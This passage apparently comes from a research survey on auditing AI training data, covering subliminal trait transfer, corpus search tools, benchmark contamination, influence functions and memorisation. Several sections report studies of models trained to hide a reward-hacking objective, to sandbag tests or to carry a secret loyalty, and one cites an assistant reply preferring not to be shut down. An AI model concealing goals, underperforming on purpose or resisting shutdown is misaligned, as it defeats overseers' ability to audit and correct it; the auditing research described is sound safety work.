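But the effect isn't universal. Another open-weight model, Ministral 8B, showed almost none of it, and some Qwen students became less likely to name the animal their teacher favored. Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. In one setup, a student originally named wolves 8.9% of the time. After training, it named them 50.4% of the time when the test used the same opening instructions as its training, but only 12.9% of the time without them.

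Nief and colleagues concluded that LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights, produced the effect, because the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. LoRA can't be the whole explanation, because Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since produced the effect without it in a small Pythia model. They also passed preferences between models that started from different random weights, which Cloud and colleagues had mostly failed to do.

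These transfers between different models were usually weak. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did. Among those students, the median rise in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, only 19% of students beat every control, and the median rise among them was 0.8 points. Many of the strongest transfers between Pythia models also came after long training that made the student worse at language in general.

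Tang and colleagues found that data can contain a measurable trace of the trait. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher had used each number. This preserved between 40% and 92% of the effect in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in models from the OLMo family. An auditor with a full copy of the data could count the numbers, but would need a comparison set from an ordinary teacher to notice anything odd. Even then, the auditor couldn't tell from the counts that the trait was a love of elephants.

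Access to both the data and the model makes it possible to find an unknown trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts with several datasets that the same teacher wrote for different tasks. It fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same base model on each dataset and records how the weights change. Each dataset teaches different skills, but the teacher's trait should push the weights in nearly the same direction every time. If Δ̄ is the average change and S measures how much the changes vary, the estimated direction of the trait is S⁻¹Δ̄, scaled to length one. Multiplying by S⁻¹ reduces the influence of directions in which the changes vary most across datasets.

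The auditor identifies the trait by moving the model's weights a long way in that direction and observing how its behaviour changes. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, the altered model mentioned the teacher's favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions. Moving the weights in the opposite direction suppressed the preference with almost no effect on the model's abilities.

The method only works if the trait affects all the datasets in a similar way and isn't needed for the tasks. It also returns a direction even when there is no trait, so Egan and colleagues treat it as a screening tool. An outsider would need copies of the datasets, the base model's weights and enough computing power to fine-tune it several times. In this case, subliminal learning is a reason to give auditors other access along with the data.

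An auditor could learn about the trait more easily from an accurate record of where the data came from. If the record showed which model generated the numbers, and that the model had been instructed to love cats, the auditor would know what to test for. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra provides part of such a record by naming the models that generated its synthetic data. But a developer can't record a trait that it doesn't know the teacher model has.

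### Why the developer chose the data

Orr goes further and argues that accountability depends more on how and why developers built a dataset than on what it contains. Developers build datasets by trial and error, and early decisions affect everything that follows. Their documentation, written afterwards, presents the process as a tidy series of steps. Readers never learn which alternatives the developers considered, so they can't see that someone could have challenged the developers' choices. For example, if a quality filter removed most pages in a minority language, speakers of that language could argue their case better if they knew the developers had considered and rejected another filter.

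Orr is right that data can't reveal what developers considered, but reasons are hard to check without data. As the Apertus opt-outs showed, a company could honestly give "respect for website owners" as its reason for removing either very little data or nearly all of it. Developers can also make important choices without having a reason. For example, even a frank developer that had never tested tables couldn't explain how its choice of text extractor affected a model's answers about them.

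Explanations also tend to favour the people who give them, especially when they are written after a complaint. Notes and test results from the time of the decision would be better evidence, as would sworn testimony like that of the OpenAI witness in the New York Times case. Courts can compel such evidence, but most researchers can't.

### What the auditing games tested

A 2025 experiment came closer to comparing these kinds of access. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the system that scores a model's answers. Four teams that didn't know the objective then tried to find it.

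*AuditBench* (2026) reports that three of the four teams uncovered the model's objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, access to the model's weights and training data was enough to do this, while a team that could only query the model failed. The methods that worked included searching the training data and prompting the model in ways designed to expose its behaviour. Teams also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into pieces that people can interpret.

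This counts against the view that querying a model is always enough. A model that hides its objective is harder to audit than a hiring system whose decisions an auditor can count. But the game doesn't show whether the successful teams benefited more from the weights or from the data, because they had both and the unsuccessful team had neither. Since only one team lacked both, its failure could also have been due to skill or luck. To separate the effects, researchers would need several teams with only the weights and several with only the data.

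Later studies haven't done this. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game about models that deliberately do badly on tests, but the game had ten models and only one team of auditors, so it couldn't compare teams with different access. *AuditBench* tests auditing tools on models with many kinds of hidden behaviour, but it mainly compares tools, behaviours and ways of training the models rather than kinds of access. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) did compare queries with data. Querying the models mostly failed to expose a hidden loyalty, while a review of sampled training data flagged suspicious examples. However, the study didn't test what auditors could find with the weights.

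## Checks that need only reading and searching

Inspection lets an examiner read a random sample, look up a particular item, or have a program count something in every document. Which of these they need depends on the question.

### Who and what the data represents

An examiner can find out whose writing a corpus contains by drawing documents at random, sorting them by country, date or dialect, and calculating the shares. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) is an early audit of this kind, covering C4, the corpus that Google made from one Common Crawl snapshot. Dodge, Sap and colleagues looked up the server locations of 175,000 randomly chosen pages and found 51.3% in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03% as many, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is only a rough guide to where an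 author lives, since many websites use data centres abroad.

The size of the corpus hardly affects the accuracy of such an estimate. With a sample of 175,000 pages, the margin of error on the American share is about a quarter of a percentage point, whether the corpus has millions of pages or billions. Estimates for small groups are much less precise. The Nigerian figure is based on only about 27 pages, so chance alone could have moved it by a third in either direction.

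A finished corpus doesn't show what its makers removed. When Google built C4, it discarded every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. Dodge and colleagues made a version without that filter and compared the two. In a sample of 100,000 discarded documents, only 31% were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science or law. The filter removed 42% of documents that were probably in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. A statistical model trained on tweets assigned the dialects, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is large. Someone who inspected only the finished corpus could have learned that 0.07% of its documents were in African American English, but not how much the filter had reduced that share.

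Dodge and colleagues also looked for the source of a known bias. A model trained on C4 tended to link "Jewish" with good qualities and "Arab" with bad ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally charged words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The researchers acknowledged that this is only a correlation. Someone reading the data can find a plausible source of a bias, but can't show that the model would be fairer without that text.

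### Looking up one person or one book

An author who wants to know whether a developer used her book needs a membership query, because a random sample is almost useless for finding one document. OLMo 2 32B, a fully open language model, was trained on about 3.2 billion documents. If her book were one of them, a random sample of three million documents would have about a one in a thousand chance of including it.

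Reading trillions of words for every query would take far too long, so search tools sort the text in advance. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, did this with a suffix array. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of the text. The text "the cat saw the dog" has five suffixes that start at a word, shown here in alphabetical order:

| Starts at word | Suffix |
|---|---|
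| 2 | cat saw the dog |
| 5 | dog |
| 3 | saw the dog |
| 1 | the cat saw the dog |
| 4 | the dog |

The suffix array is the left-hand column: 2, 5, 3, 1, 4. Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so both occurrences of "the" are in the last two rows. To find a phrase, the program checks whether it comes before or after the middle row alphabetically, ignores the other half, and repeats this on the half that remains. Even with a trillion rows, this takes about 40 steps. The program finds the first and last matching rows, and the number of rows from first to last, inclusive, is the number of times the phrase occurs.

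For RedPajama, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, one large computer took about two days to build the index, which fills roughly 10 terabytes. Counting a phrase of any length with it takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, used a compressed relative of the suffix array that takes up 44% as much space as the text. They indexed 46 terabytes of web text and made it publicly searchable. Short queries take up to 0.4 seconds, and very long ones take up to 25 seconds.

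Other tools answer membership queries for particular kinds of data. In 2023 Hugging Face described an index that finds images in LAION from a description, and a tool that shows which parts of a piece of code appear in The Stack. The company also suggested that developers use the records attached to their data to let people check whether their work is included, which would make it easier for those people to opt out.

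An author is better off searching for about ten unremarkable sentences from different chapters than for a famous line. If all ten appear, the data probably contains most of the book. If none do, the book may still be there, because an exact search misses a sentence when the stored copy has a different kind of quotation mark or a word split across two lines. For people looking for their own data, a phone number is a better query than a name, which thousands of people may share. However, the redaction in tools such as the ROOTS search may hide the details by which people would recognise themselves.

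Despite these problems, a search is much firmer evidence than membership inference. It is also better evidence than getting a chatbot to recite the book, because, as Shen and colleagues note, models can produce a passage word for word even when it wasn't in their training data.

### Tracing an answer with OLMoTrace

OLMoTrace, a public tool from the Allen Institute for AI, starts with a model's answer and searches the training data for matching text. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it works:

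1. It finds the longest passages in the answer that appear word for word in the training data. A passage can't run past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps those least likely to occur by chance, judging by how common their tokens are. The number it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, so an answer of 458 tokens keeps 23 passages.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage, choosing at random if there are more.
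4. It merges overlapping passages and ranks the documents by how closely their wording matches the conversation.

Users see the matching passages highlighted next to the documents that contain them. The tool searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of the model's training data, including the fine-tuning stages, in about 4.5 seconds on average. In one example, a model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". The user could open a document containing the same words, find the web page it came from, and judge whether the page was reliable.

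The matching document may have had nothing to do with the answer, and Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat matches as causes or as supporting evidence. The model may have learned about the Space Needle from many other pages that worded the fact differently. Short matches are also common in text that nobody copied. The infini-gram paper compared human writing with the Pile after removing documents from the Pile that overlapped heavily with that writing, and found that at least half of the tokens still followed a sequence of six or more tokens that appeared in the corpus.

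OLMoTrace can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that when someone renames the variables in a piece of code, the tool finds only short fragments that many programs share, and the true source no longer ranks first. The tool would also miss the source in subliminal learning, where a model can learn to love cats from lists of numbers, because the model's answer "cat" matches nothing in those lists.

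*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to study a model's moral judgements. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning and about 1% were in its decision. A decision is probably much shorter than the reasoning before it, so this doesn't show that the model reached its decisions independently of its training data. Someone would have to train the model without a particular document to learn whether that document affected a decision.

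### Why samples miss rare hazards

If one document in a million contains instructions for making a nerve agent, an examiner needs a random sample of about three million documents for a 95% chance of seeing at least one that does. With a sample of one million, the chance of missing them all is 37%. In general, if p is the share of such documents, the chance that a random sample of n documents contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) for small p. Setting this to 0.05 gives n = ln(20)/p, or about 3/p.

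Reading three million documents at a minute each would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. That sample would contain about three of the dangerous documents on average, while a corpus the size of OLMo 2's would contain about 3,200. Reading the sample might show that the developer's filter had failed, but it would not find everything the filter missed.

Real corpora can contain unwanted text at similar rates. *FLUX* (2026) searched about 62 million documents for overlap with test questions and found it in 243, or about four per million. A sample of 175,000, which was large enough to estimate the American share of C4, would have had about a 50% chance of missing all 243.

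To find rare hazards, an examiner has to search every document. Searching for particular words is a quick way to start, but it produces many false alarms, as C4's word list did, and misses hateful text that uses ordinary words. It is also little help with pictures, such as the illegal images that researchers found through LAION-5B. A program that scores every document for signs of danger can reduce millions of documents to a few thousand for people to read, though it will miss hazards it wasn't designed to recognise. If the examiner isn't allowed to copy the data, the data holder can run the program.

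### Test questions in the training data

To look for train-test overlap, examiners usually cut each test question into overlapping pieces and search the corpus for each piece. One common method, which OpenAI used for GPT-3, takes pieces of 13 words. A 20-word question has eight such pieces, starting at words 1 to 8. If six of them occur in the corpus, the overlap is 75%.

That would happen if a web page copied the question but changed the second word, because only the first two pieces contain that word. Changing the tenth word instead would reduce the overlap to zero, because all eight pieces contain it. A paraphrase would also score zero, even if it came with the correct answer.

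Xu and colleagues used pieces of 50 characters and called a question "dirty" if at least 80% of its pieces appeared in the corpus. They checked up to 1,000 questions from each of 24 tests. The results for seven of them show how much the overlap varies:

| Test | Subject | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Web crawl, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Reading comprehension | 2.8% | 40.1% | 2.7% |
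| ARC-Challenge | School science | 1.4% | 32.6% | 11.9% |
| MMLU | Exams in many subjects | 13.2% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| GPQA | Graduate science | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some of these figures are easy to misread. AIME 2024 and GPQA are missing from the Pile and DCLM-baseline because those corpora are older than the tests. The 10% figure for AIME 2024 represents only three questions. For SQuAD, Xu and colleagues checked the Wikipedia passages that the questions are about, so a match doesn't mean the answers leaked.

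A language model sorted the dirty questions by what the matching documents contained. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% appeared with the correct answer in the same format as in the test. In the January 2025 crawl, 58% did, and another 30.2% appeared without an answer. In each corpus, between 1% and 3% were false alarms, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which matched a line in an unrelated conversation.

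These searches covered public corpora. Developers can also search their own data and remove test questions before training. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of fully open models whose developers scanned the training data for 208 tests and removed material from the 18 whose results they report. They deleted 88,625 documents from the datasets they had finished cleaning. MMLU and a harder version of it accounted for 84.6% of the matches. No dataset had matches in more than 0.026% of its documents.

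A rate that low can be misleading, because a test score depends on the share of the test that leaked, not the share of the corpus that contains it. *FLUX* calls its 243 documents negligible relative to the size of the corpus, but they overlapped with 517 test items, 322 of them from MMLU.

Searching a sample of the corpus also understates overlap. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports that in nine of twelve tests, fewer than 0.3% of items matched in any sample. The samples had at most a million documents from each of four corpora, so they could easily have missed questions that appear on only one or two web pages.

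Exact searches miss far more than these figures suggest. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for documents that set the same task as a test question in different words. They converted all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. A language model then judged whether the closest matches were equivalent. They found equivalents for 76% of the problems in CodeForces and every problem in MBPP, both programming tests. Matching 13-word pieces would have caught only 6.1% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.1% of the MBPP pairs.

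Such equivalents can raise scores even on questions that have no equivalent in the data. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on reworded versions of half the questions in a reasoning test, at about the rate they had estimated for real data, scores on the other half rose by 10 to 11 percentage points.

They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of a logic test in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The developers have since fixed this. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), they had focused their search for test questions on mid-training, an earlier stage, because models memorise most near the end of training. An examiner given only the pretraining text would also have missed these copies.

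Some developers now look for rewordings themselves. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a check of post-training data that combined similarity searches with a language model as judge. The check found samples related to 1,808 test questions (6% of those checked) in 22 of 30 tests. When a model's training data is secret, outsiders can only test whether the model reproduces the questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) did this for four models and cautions that finding no match doesn't show the training data was clean.

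### What a search box can't answer

People can only search for something they have already thought of. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a search tool for ten corpora in *What's In My Big Data?*, but many of their most surprising findings came from a program that counted things in every document. About half of the documents in RedPajama and in an English part of LAION were duplicates. One web address belonging to Shopify, a company that hosts online shops, supplied about 6% of the LAION entries. The most common ten-token sequence in the Pile was ten hyphens in a row, which few people would think to look up. Some document lengths were far more common than neighboring lengths, often because a program had filled in a template or cut documents off at a fixed number of characters.

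An index's design also limits what people can search for. The compressed index that Xu and colleagues built can't efficiently find documents that contain two separate phrases, so it is poorly suited to finding pages that mention both a person's name and an illness. The original infini-gram can do this but takes up much more storage space. Search services can also go offline. Dodge and colleagues planned to keep their C4 search online only until the end of 2021, although they released the corpus for download.

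A data holder can add functions on request, but each one takes time and needs the holder's agreement. Spiesberger and colleagues needed to compare documents by meaning, which an index of exact words can't do, however many queries it allows. They computed embeddings instead, which took about two days on eight high-end processors. They didn't have to ask the developers because Olmo 3's data was free to download.

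## Checks that need a full copy to compute on

To compare documents by meaning, a program has to read every document, but it needs only the text. Some other checks need both the text and the model. For instance, to estimate which training examples caused an answer, a researcher has to run each example through the model and calculate how training on it would change the weights. A search tool such as OLMoTrace can't supply those calculations because an index of words doesn't contain them.

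Data attribution estimates how individual training examples affect a model. The most direct method would be to remove one example, retrain the model and see what changed, but doing this for every document in a corpus of a billion would take a billion training runs. Influence functions estimate the change from a single trained model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017.

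### The formula

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the influence of a training example z as

influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and L(z, θ) is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the example. The researcher chooses f, the quantity to explain, such as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives a particular answer. The formula has three factors:

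- *The gradient on the training example*, ∇L(z, θ), has one number for each parameter. It shows how fast the loss on that example would rise if the parameter increased. Training pushes the parameters the other way, which is why the formula has a minus sign.
- *The inverse Hessian*, H⁻¹, turns that push into an estimated movement. The Hessian describes how sharply the average loss over all the data curves around the current parameters. Where it curves sharply, moving a parameter would quickly make other predictions worse, so one example can hardly shift it. Where the loss is nearly flat, one example can shift the parameters a long way.
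- *The gradient on the query*, ∇f(θ), shows how much the answer's log probability would change as each parameter moved.

A positive influence means that giving the example more weight would make the answer more likely. To estimate the effect of removing one of N examples, the researcher multiplies the influence by −1/N.

### A model with one parameter

Suppose a model always predicts the same number, θ, and its training data is 2, 4 and 9. If the loss on each number x is half the squared error, ½(θ − x)², the average loss is lowest at the mean, so the trained model predicts 5. Its prediction without the 9 can be estimated as follows:

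1. The gradient on the 9 is θ − x, or 5 − 9 = −4.
2. The Hessian is 1, because the gradient rises by 1 whenever θ does. Its inverse is also 1.
3. The quantity to explain is the prediction itself, so the gradient on the query is 1.
4. The influence is −(1 × 1 × −4) = 4.
5. Multiplying by −1/3 gives a change of −1.33, so the estimate is 3.67.

The true answer is 3, the mean of 2 and 4. The formula calculates how fast the prediction changes when the weight of the 9 is cut slightly, and applies that rate all the way to zero weight. But the rate increases as the total weight shrinks. By the end, the same small cut moves the prediction 2.25 times as far as at the start.

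| Number removed | Gradient on it | Estimated prediction | True prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 5.33 | 5.5 |
| 9 | −4 | 3.67 | 3 |

Each estimated change is two thirds of the true one, but the estimates rank the three numbers correctly, which is mostly what researchers use influence scores for. With 1,000 numbers instead of three, the estimated changes would be 99.9% of the true ones.

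One document is a tiny part of a language model's data, so this error should be small. Larger errors come from the formula's assumption that training has reached a single lowest point of the loss. Developers usually stop earlier, and many different sets of weights can fit the data equally well. Grosse and colleagues therefore present their scores as approximations of a small adjustment to the finished model that keeps it close to its current state, rather than as predictions of what retraining would do.

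### Influence in large models

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with a billion parameters it would contain a quintillion numbers. Grosse and colleagues approximated it one layer at a time, which let them calculate influences for models of up to 52 billion parameters. One of their queries was a reply in which an AI assistant, asked to consent to being shut down, said it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with its human crew to stay.

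The passages don't fully explain the assistant's reply. The assistant was a fine-tuned model, but the calculations used pretrained models, so the results are about how such a reply became possible rather than why the assistant produced it. No single passage had much effect either. An influence of 1 means that one more copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7, and no passage reached that level in the eight queries for which the team plotted scores.

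Calculating gradients for a whole pretraining corpus takes about as much computation as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues instead searched at least 10 million sequences, and handled many queries in one pass to share the computation between them. They also tried using keyword search to pick 10,000 candidates for each query. This took much less computation, but it could miss the most interesting cases, where an influential passage shares few words with the answer.

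Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. They then searched the full corpus for the sources of 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located. Their method, TrackStar, compresses the gradient on each passage to 65,536 numbers and stores it for later queries. They compared it with BM25, a standard keyword search.

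| Test | BM25 | TrackStar |
|---|---|---|
| Facts for which the top ten results include a passage that states the fact | 84.5% | 51.5% |
| Average rise in the right answer's probability after one training step on a retrieved passage | 0.83 points | 2.11 points |

Keyword search was better at finding passages that state a fact, and TrackStar was better at finding passages that change the model's answer. For the claim that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, TrackStar's top passage was about a California professor whose first name is Alemayehu, so the model may have been guessing from the name. Some other results were unrelated to the claim. For Cadillac's origins in Detroit, the top passage advertised a podcast about games and comics.

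The second test favours TrackStar somewhat, because a training step follows the same kind of gradient that TrackStar compares. The test also measures a passage's effect on the finished model, which may differ from its effect during training. If the model learned a common fact early, training the finished model on another statement of it will have little effect. The gap still matters in practice, because an author who wants to show that her article contained a fact should use a keyword search, while a developer trying to correct a wrong answer may need to find passages that never state it.

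In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions on models trained with and without certain sentences. The removed sentences either showed a point of grammar or mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. For the answers that only the full model got right, they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences were among those removed. The share reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but was at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, it was at most 35% with one corpus and 26% with Wikipedia.

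In the Wikipedia model, only 19% of the top sentences for facts mentioned both halves of the fact, and 66% mentioned just one. The scores may still be right. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on facts the corpus covered from 20.5% to 17.3%, so the model could often answer without them, and sentences mentioning only one half may have helped. But 22% of the top results were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to a step in their calculation that favours very short sentences. Keyword search also found the reflexives perfectly. These were small models trained once each, so the percentages may not hold for larger ones.

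Influence scores can also miss the combined effect of a group of documents. If a thousand pages state the same fact, removing any one of them may barely change the model, even though removing all of them would change it a lot.

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) adjust the model slightly to make an answer more likely, and separately to make it less likely, then measure how the model's loss on the training examples changes. This method doesn't need the Hessian, but a researcher still needs both the model and the examples.

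### Why the final weights may not be enough

A finished model contains only part of the evidence about how it learned. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that data which helped form an ability may add little once the model has it. Researchers can use checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training, to calculate an example's effect closer to when the model learned from it.

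In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared methods that use different amounts of this history. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times to obtain true effects. They then measured how well each method's scores predicted those effects for 50 test passages, using a correlation in which 1 means a perfect ranking.

| Method | What it uses | Correlation with the true effects |
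|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of the training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC, the method from 2023 | One model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | One model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC has a large advantage, but anyone using it has to train the model themselves and save what they need to work backwards through each step. For pretraining, that takes the data, the code and enough computing power for the whole run. The developers of Llama and Qwen released only their final checkpoints, so outsiders can use MAGIC and SOURCE on those models only for fine-tuning they do themselves.

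Methods that follow the training run also need some easily overlooked details. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists the exact batches, their order and the learning rate, which controls the size of each step. The optimiser, the rule for turning gradients into weight changes, matters too. Earlier methods assumed a simpler optimiser than AdamW, which most developers use. When Deng and colleagues accounted for AdamW in a test on GPT-2, the correlation between estimated and true effects rose from 0.37 to 0.73. Estimates were still less accurate for examples followed by a lot of training, so the early part of a long run is the hardest to study.

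Even a fully open model can lack some of these records. Pythia comes with its data and many checkpoints, but not the optimiser's saved state. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) therefore had to leave one term out of its calculation and estimate another from samples of the data.

How much of this history a researcher needs depends on the question. Biderman and colleagues distinguish between asking how an example would affect a model if someone reshuffled the data and trained again, and asking how it affected this particular model. Answering the second question requires the order of the training data, whose effect averages out in the first. A newspaper that wants to know how much a specific chatbot gained from its articles is asking the second question.

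Without a model's actual training data, researchers can identify only the kind of text that may have shaped its behaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied why fine-tuning a model on subtly harmful advice in one field can make it behave badly in others. They found internal features that produced this behaviour in four open-weight models. Strengthening one of these features raised the share of harmful answers to 62%. The models' pretraining data was secret, so the researchers searched a million documents from a public corpus for text that activated the features, and found many stories about villains and domination. The models may have learned the features from similar stories, but researchers can't identify which ones without the pretraining data, or check whether it included the documents they found.

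### What predicts memorisation

A model has memorised a passage if it can reproduce the passage word for word. *Don't Forget!* uses a common test, in which researchers give the model the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and check whether it produces the next 32 exactly. To learn what makes memorisation likely, they have to test many sequences, count the copies of each in the corpus and find out when they appeared in training. A search index can count copies of one passage, but it doesn't contain the model's output or the training steps.

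Many of the texts that models memorise are ones people copy often. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) gave a small OLMo model the first 25 tokens of documents from its training data, and the model completed many of them exactly, especially software licences. But licences are also formulaic, so they might be easier to memorise regardless of the number of copies.

Researchers can separate the two explanations by planting passages in the data. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) divided 33,720 excerpts from old books into 12 groups that were equally hard to predict beforehand. It then trained models with 3 billion parameters on data containing each excerpt between one and 128 times, depending on its group. Differences in memorisation between the groups should therefore come from repetition rather than the text.

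*Apertus* (2025), the report on the first Apertus models, describes a similar test in which neither model memorised the planted book passages, even after 128 exposures and with prompts of up to 5,000 tokens from the passage. The developers had used Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the loss, so the models were never trained to predict a passage as an unbroken sequence. Someone who counted copies in the corpus without knowing this would probably have expected the models to reproduce the passages.

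Partial repetition of a passage is also linked to memorisation. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) counts how often the eight-token pieces of a passage occur elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. In one group of passages from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, the median count was about 5,100 for passages that a Pythia model memorised and 105 for the others. Overlap with the pretraining data also affected how the model learned a passage during fine-tuning, so a researcher who had only the fine-tuning data would miss part of the explanation.

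The effect of data order is less settled. Pythia's developers expected models to memorise later data more. Their first experiments found no such effect, but Biderman and colleagues report that later work with better methods confirmed it. Models also seem to absorb text most readily about 10% to 20% of the way through training, and they gradually forget early passages that they don't see again. In the Apertus report, traces of the planted passages seemed stronger from the first 9 trillion tokens than from the next 3 trillion, which hints at the opposite pattern. But those traces fell well short of recitation, so they are weak evidence against the Pythia result.

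Nobody can yet reliably predict, without training a large model, which passages it will memorise. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) argues that people overrate the danger of models copying pretraining data verbatim, especially text that appeared fewer than four times. That may reassure someone whose address was on one web page, but to apply the argument to a particular model, a researcher must count how often the text appears in the training data, including reposts with small changes, and know whether the developer repeated the data during training.

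### Running the code on the holder's machines

A researcher doesn't need to own a copy of the data for any of this, because the holder could run the calculations, and would find some of them easier than an outsider would. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, describe software that records the gradient on each example during an ordinary training run, without changes to the training code, and can save it for later analysis. They ran attribution methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four high-end processors, but each run covered only 512 sequences of 512 tokens, a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus.

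Storage is a problem at full scale. TrackStar's index of C4 takes up 87 terabytes. At the same rate, the 4.6 trillion tokens that OLMoTrace searches would need about 2,500 terabytes. Bergson, the software from Quirke and colleagues, can avoid this by passing over the data once, using queries the researcher has fixed in advance, and keeping only the scores. But each new question then requires another pass, which takes compute comparable to training, and a holder is unlikely to pay for many passes.

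That would be a serious restriction, because attribution often takes several attempts. When Chang and colleagues used an earlier method, TRAK, to find a fact among about 300 sentences, it seemed to work. It scored 0.401, where 1 would mean the right sentence always came first. When they used it to search 19.6 million sentences, the score fell to 0.001. They had to compare several corrections at that scale to see which ones helped.

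Matlin and colleagues describe how another team ranked documents by their influence on a small Pythia model's toxic language. Removing the top 10% reduced toxicity by no more than a tenth. The team then looked at individual tokens and found that the document scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. Limiting what the model learned from the worst clusters of tokens reduced toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. If a data holder had offered only a ranking of documents, the team might have concluded that the data didn't cause the toxicity.

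A secure enclave could run approved code and return the scores, but a ranking of passages is hard to interpret without reading them. Someone had to read the Alemayehu passage to see why it might matter. It would be better to give researchers an account on the data holder's computers, with access to the data, weights and checkpoints. They could read the passages they found and change their code freely, and the holder would review only what they took away.

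The holder could still see what researchers were investigating and ration their computing time. A download avoids both problems for teams that can use it. Sindlinger and colleagues needed about 1,730 hours of processor time for their small models, which many universities could afford. A team that can store a corpus of trillions of tokens but can't afford to calculate gradients on it would be better off with the account.

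## Checks that need the data to be changed and the model trained again

A researcher who can change the training data and train the model again can measure how the change affects the model, whereas influence functions only estimate the effect. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes such changes in the terms of a medical trial, with the mix of data as the treatment and the model's performance as the outcome. The researcher trains two models that differ only in one part of the data, tests both in the same way, and attributes any difference in the results to that part.

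Reading the data can't replace changing it and training again, because many features of a corpus vary together. Dodge and colleagues found a plausible source in C4 for one model bias, but they would have had to retrain the model without the suspect paragraphs to learn whether those paragraphs contributed to the bias.

### Changing one row of text

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, made this comparison with the smallest change they could. They trained 32 GPT-2 models from scratch, each with 124 million parameters, on about 2.5 billion tokens. The models were in eight sets of four, and the four models in a set had the same random start. Each training step used 256 rows of text. At step 200 of 9,536, three models in each set had one row replaced with a row containing a short passage, and the fourth had no change. Each of the three got a different passage, and every set used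 the same three passages. Until step 200, the models in a set were bit-for-bit identical.

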